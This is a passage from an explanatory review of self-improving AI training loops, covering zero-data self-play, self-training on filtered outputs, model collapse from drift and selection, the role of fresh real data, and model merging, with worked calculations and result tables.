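The strongest evidence against a general limit comes from models that had no earlier knowledge to reweight. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started two small networks, a generator and a learner, from random weights. The generator writes programs in a minimal language that can in principle express any computation. A simulated computer runs each program and outputs a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). The learner practices predicting each byte from those before it.

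The generator needs a reward that identifies useful sequences. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding sequences that the learner found hard to predict, but a program can make any sequence hard by inserting random bytes, and the learner gains nothing from studying them. They chose instead to reward sequences that would push the learner further in the direction it had recently been moving. In simplified form, the reward is

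|g · P(θ_old − θ_now)|,

where θ_now is the learner's current weights, θ_old is its weights halfway through the run so far, g is the slope of its prediction error on the new sequence, and P rescales each weight. At round 1,000, θ_old comes from round 500. A sequence that the learner has mastered gives a slope close to zero. Random bytes give a slope that has little to do with what it has been learning. Both therefore earn little.

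Several of the safeguards resemble those in game training. The system replays old programs to prevent forgetting and penalizes the generator for moving too far from a fixed random way of writing programs. It also makes small changes to successful programs, which adds variants that the generator might rarely write itself.

Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on text, images, speech, music and DNA without training it on any of them. Its predictions improved steadily with more computing, and much faster than those of a learner trained on random programs in the same language. By round 512, the generator had written a program that produces the Fibonacci sequence. Generating programs at random would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds to produce one. Given enough examples, the learner could also do new tasks, such as reversing a string, with almost perfect accuracy.

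To check that the generator was improving and not just adapting to one learner's quirks, the researchers trained new learners from scratch on programs from different stretches of its history. Learners that were also trained on programs from later stages made better predictions about real data.

Self-play can therefore create abilities that neither network had at the start, but this does not show that Absolute Zero's solver can gain such abilities. Cowsik and colleagues' learner always receives the correct next byte, which the simulated computer calculates, so it can learn a pattern that it would never have produced. Absolute Zero's solver learns only whether its own answers were right. The argument about the base model applies to that kind of feedback, and Cowsik and colleagues did not run a pass@k test on reasoning problems.

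The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the smallest model in Chae and colleagues' study. Cowsik and colleagues used some real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, but not to train the networks' weights. The learner trained by self-play did better than one trained on artificial grammars on images, music and speech, but worse on text and code.

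Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* reports another experiment in which this kind of self-play helped a model learn faster when it later trained on real data. However, the method cannot supply facts about the world, such as the name of a particular river. A model cannot derive these by computation alone, whereas a program can generate the Fibonacci sequence without having seen it.

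## Training each generation on the last one's output

A new generation usually inherits its parent's weights, but it can also inherit data. The current model writes answers, a program keeps some of them, and the next model trains on those. A strategy can disappear from this data because the filter rejects it or because the model happened not to use it in the sample. The two causes look alike in a single run but need different remedies, since a better filter cannot recover an answer that the model never wrote.

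### Keeping only the correct answers

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning on thousands of questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the model on it, and used the trained model to write the next set. Each round restarted training from the original weights, so only the written reasoning and answers passed from one generation to the next. The method reached 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, close to the 73.0% scored by a model 30 times larger that had been trained to answer directly.

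The loop stalls when the model stops solving new problems, because a failed problem adds nothing to the data. Zelikman and colleagues therefore showed the model the correct answer to each failed problem, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning without the hint. This can add strategies that the model would rarely find by itself, but it can also add bad reasoning. When Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried it in *Beyond Human Data*, many more solutions reached the right answer through wrong steps.

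*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) replaced the answer key with a graded reward. The model writes a large set of outputs, then trains on those that score above a threshold. It repeats this training several times, with a higher threshold each time. The method improved machine translation, according to *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024).

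ReST continues training the previous round's model. Singh and colleagues instead trained the base model afresh in each round, as STaR does, and got similar results on the training task and much better results on other tasks. Passing on data without weights may therefore limit the side effects of repeated training.

### How a filter removes a useful method

Singh and colleagues show that, in each round, an answer's target share is proportional to its old share times its reward. This is the discrete-time replicator equation.

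Suppose a model uses two solution methods equally often. The first solves 60 of 100 training problems and the second solves the other 40. If the model uses the same mix of methods on every problem, 60% of the correct answers come from the first method, so its share rises to 60% after one round. Each further round multiplies the ratio of the first method's share to the second's by 60/40.

| Rounds | Share of the first method | Problems solved in one attempt | Problems solved within ten attempts |
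|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 88% | 58% | 88% |
| 10 | 98% | 60% | 66% |

Each round improves the model's score on one attempt, but the model gradually loses the only method that works on 40 of the problems. A model that could tell which method each problem needs would keep both and solve all 100 on the first attempt. Real models probably fall between these two cases.

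The program can also prevent this loss by keeping the same number of correct answers for every problem. The first method then supplies 60% of the data in every round, as long as the model still solves each problem at least once.

Real runs do not always lose breadth. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, gains faded after a couple of rounds, but the trained models still had a higher pass@k than the base model. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model revises its answers using a verifier's comments. Its pass@k generally rose for about ten rounds, and the best number of rounds was often higher for harder problems. But too many rounds can do harm. In *Learning to Reason and Use Tools through Unsupervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the first round of filtering and training brought the largest gain, and the researchers stopped after the fifth because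 the sixth made the model worse.

In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) changed how the model writes its answers instead of how the program filters them. They asked Qwen3-4B to list several approaches to a programming problem and then write a solution using each. They tested the trained models on held-out problems that the base model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts.

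| Training data | Solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.9% |
| Correct answers from 64 ordinary samples per problem | 1.8% |
| Correct answers from 4 listed approaches per problem | 7.6% |
| Only incorrect answers from 4 listed approaches per problem | 5.4% |

Wrong answers from varied approaches were more useful for training than correct answers from the model's usual ones. The problems are very hard and success rates remain low, but the result suggests that filtering for correctness can discard much of what would help the next generation.

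### The theory of curated output

People also act as a filter when they choose which generated images to publish. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model a person who sees K outputs and picks one. If output x has reward r(x), the probability of picking the k-th is

e^(r(x_k)) / Σ_j e^(r(x_j)).

The next model trains on the picks. When K is very large, each output's new share is its old share times e^r, divided by the average of e^r. If e^r is 0.6 for one method and 0.4 for the other, this formula reproduces the table of rounds above. With K = 2, the first method's share rises only to 55% in the first round, because in half the pairs both outputs use the same method, so either pick gives the same result.

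Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × (variance of e^r)/(largest e^r).

In the example, the variance starts at 0.01, so with a large K the average must rise by at least 0.017. It rises by 0.02, from 0.50 to 0.52. As the weaker method disappears, the variance falls towards zero and so does the improvement. The model eventually produces only the highest-reward outputs the first model could produce.

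The proof assumes that the model can reproduce any distribution exactly, that data is unlimited, and that the reward is fixed and has an upper limit. For the model to settle on a definite final mix of outputs, the first model must also give the best outputs nonzero probability. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) replaces the fixed reward with human preferences that change along with the model, which makes drift in those preferences a further risk.

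Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on small images from ten classes, such as airplanes and dogs. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and the program kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the model eventually generated almost only airplanes. In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top class for each image. This reward didn't specify a class, but the number of images per class still became increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

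In one run, mixing in real images as two thirds of each training set kept the classes roughly even, and the average reward still rose before leveling off. If the model learns such a training set exactly, no class can fall below two thirds of its share of the real data, however strongly the filter selects against it.

### Losing strategies by chance

Because a real training set is a finite sample, the shares of two equally good answers change a little by chance in each generation, and eventually one answer disappears. With unlimited data, their ratio would stay the same. Geneticists call this process drift and describe it with the Wright-Fisher model, in which each generation is a random sample of the last, without selection. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) applies the Wright-Fisher model to language models by treating words as the genetic variants.

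In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) proves that the match is exact for a model that only counts word frequencies. Suppose a word has share p and the next training set is a sample of n words. The word's expected share in that sample is still p, with variance p(1 − p)/n, but there is a probability of (1 − p)^n that the word is missing, in which case the model never produces it again. With n = 200, a word with a 1% share has a 13% chance of vanishing in one generation, and a word with a 0.1% share has an 82% chance.

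To measure the overall loss, let H be the probability that two random draws from a model's output differ. The next model copies the frequencies in a sample of n outputs. Two draws from that model trace back to the same sampled output with probability 1/n, in which case they must be identical. Otherwise they trace back to two separate draws from the parent, which differ with probability H. The expected diversity is therefore (1 − 1/n)H after one generation, and after t generations it is

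H₀(1 − 1/n)^t.

With n = 200, diversity (H) falls by only 5% in ten generations and takes about 138 generations to halve. H can therefore still be high after most of the rarest items have disappeared.

Model collapse is the decline that results from repeated training on generated data. According to the summary of earlier work in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026), the rare parts of the distribution disappear first and quality declines afterwards. Drift alone would reduce overall diversity (H) very slowly in a large dataset. With a million samples, H would take about 693,000 generations to halve. A collapse within a few generations therefore suggests a small sample, a selective filter or errors in the network itself. The speed of drift depends on the number of outputs kept, so a filter that keeps 2,500 of 50,000 images also speeds up drift.

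Repeating a run from the same starting model helps separate selection from chance. In the 60/40 example, the same method wins every time, whereas two equally good methods starting at equal shares would each win about half the runs.

### Fresh data as immigration

In biology, immigrants can restore variants that a small population has lost. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) adds m verified real examples to the n inherited ones in each generation and calculates the level at which diversity stabilizes.

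The result follows from balancing a loss against a gain. Drift removes about H/n per generation. If m is much smaller than n, about 2m/n of all pairs of draws include a real example. On average these pairs differ with probability H*, the diversity of the real data, so they add about (2m/n)(H* − H). The two amounts are equal when

H = H* × 2m/(2m + 1).

The sample size n cancels because a larger inherited sample dilutes the real examples but also slows drift by the same factor. The number of real examples therefore matters, not their percentage. Conservation biologists use a similar rule of thumb of one migrant per generation.

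Rare items need many more examples. An item with share p appears at least once among m random real examples with probability about 1 − e^(−mp), which is only 63% when m = 1/p.

| Real examples per generation | Diversity kept | Chance of including an item with a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 95% | 1% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 99.98% | 95% |

Gilestro treats 1/p as a minimum, because an item that arrives as a single copy can still be lost when the next model samples from the pool.

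The diversity figures are the levels at which a lineage eventually settles. A lineage with a million inherited samples and ten real ones would take tens of thousands of generations to get close to that level, so the last column is more relevant to an operator planning ten generations.

Other work finds a greater need for real data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier studies implied. Gilestro cites a calculation that about 60% of the data should be real for regression, in which a model predicts a number. He attributes the gap to different goals, since that calculation weighs every example equally, whereas he examines which items survive.

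### How trained networks differed

Unlike the simple model, trained networks do not copy frequencies exactly. Gilestro found that networks trained on sequences gave some probability to items absent from their training data. These networks collapsed more slowly than drift predicts, but they also kept producing items that were not in the real data. Counting the surviving items understated how much the networks had degraded, so he measured how far their probabilities were from the true ones.

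An image network had the opposite bias and concentrated on its most common outputs. The experiment started with thirty kinds of handwritten digits (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses). Each new network trained only on the previous one's drawings, and within fifteen generations all the drawings were of one blurred kind. When real digits made up about 10% of the data, all thirty kinds survived. The simple model had needed about 5% real data to keep 95% of its diversity, and Gilestro attributes the difference to the network's bias.

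These experiments confirm that real data reduces collapse in trained networks, but they do not show that the exact counts carry over. The image result comes from four repeats. Gilestro says that Anthropic's Claude models wrote the code, ran the experiments under his direction and wrote the first draft. Anyone can check the formulas by hand, but the network results need to be repeated independently.

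### What merging can recover

A skill that one lineage has lost may survive in another, and merging two models can bring it back. The usual method averages their weights. Gilestro compares this with blending inheritance, an old theory in which offspring are an average of their parents. Under that theory, each cross halves a rare trait. Similarly, a change that only one of N merged models has learned shrinks to 1/N of its size.

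Merging still worked well in some cases. Gilestro trained pairs of small image classifiers until each had forgotten the classes the other knew. Each classifier scored about 50% alone, and the merged model scored 95.5%. Averaging three language-model specialists on easy tasks also produced models that did better than any single specialist on their weakest type of task.

On harder tasks, the average scored 41%, no better than the best specialist. Keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one scored 50%. This avoids dilution, but the operator has to store every specialist and know which one to use.

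Repeated merging can destroy skills. Gilestro ran three lineages of language models for six generations, each learning one new skill per generation.

| Merging rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 80% |
| Merge only if the result scores at least as well as the unmerged model | 79% |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 66% |
| Always merge with another current lineage | 27% |

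Models merged badly when they had learned conflicting conventions, such as one answering "yes" or "no" and the other "1" or "2". An operator can check for such conflicts before merging by asking both models the same questions. The more often the models disagreed, the more accuracy the merged model tended to lose, though the correlation was moderate (0.45). Introducing the conflicting skills earlier or later hardly changed when the collapse began, so conflict did not explain its timing.

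### Choosing what to add and what to store

The amount of random outside data to add depends on the rarest skill the operator wants to keep. If a skill appears in one of every 10,000 real examples, a random sample of 10,000 per generation has a 63% chance of including it, and a sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance. Adding 100 examples of the skill directly takes far less data and guarantees that the skill is included.

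Gilestro tested targeted data by dividing 1,000 items into ten topics. When the whole budget of real data went to one topic, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when the budget was spread over all ten. But the other topics then get no protection, and an operator can target only skills that someone has thought to list. Combining targeted examples with a random sample is therefore sensible.

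The operator also needs a test for each protected skill, because a test of a broad category can miss a loss within it. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained an image model on a mixture of real clothing images and its own output, some of which they had perturbed. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. They also showed that separate one-generation tests can forecast such losses, which avoids running many full chains. The forecasts were off by 3 to 6 percentage points on average for nine of ten simple models, and by 16 for the tenth, whose behavior kept changing between rounds.

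The operator should archive the original real data above all, and keep it separate from generated data. In Gilestro's simulations, a lineage that adopted its own collapsed output as the new reference never recovered what it had lost. Earlier outputs are also worth storing. According to *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, adding each generation's data to the old data avoids collapse, while training on a fixed-size sample of the archive leads to slow decline.

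Old checkpoints take more space per generation than answers do, but they preserve skills that nobody thought to test and can be used in a later merge. Failed attempts are useful if the next model has to learn how to search or debug. Riis points out that a filter that keeps only finished solutions removes the intermediate steps that model needs. The correct solutions that EvoHeir saved from rejected models also helped later models. An operator with limited space could store a few examples of every method, including those that rarely succeed, and discard repeats of the most common one.
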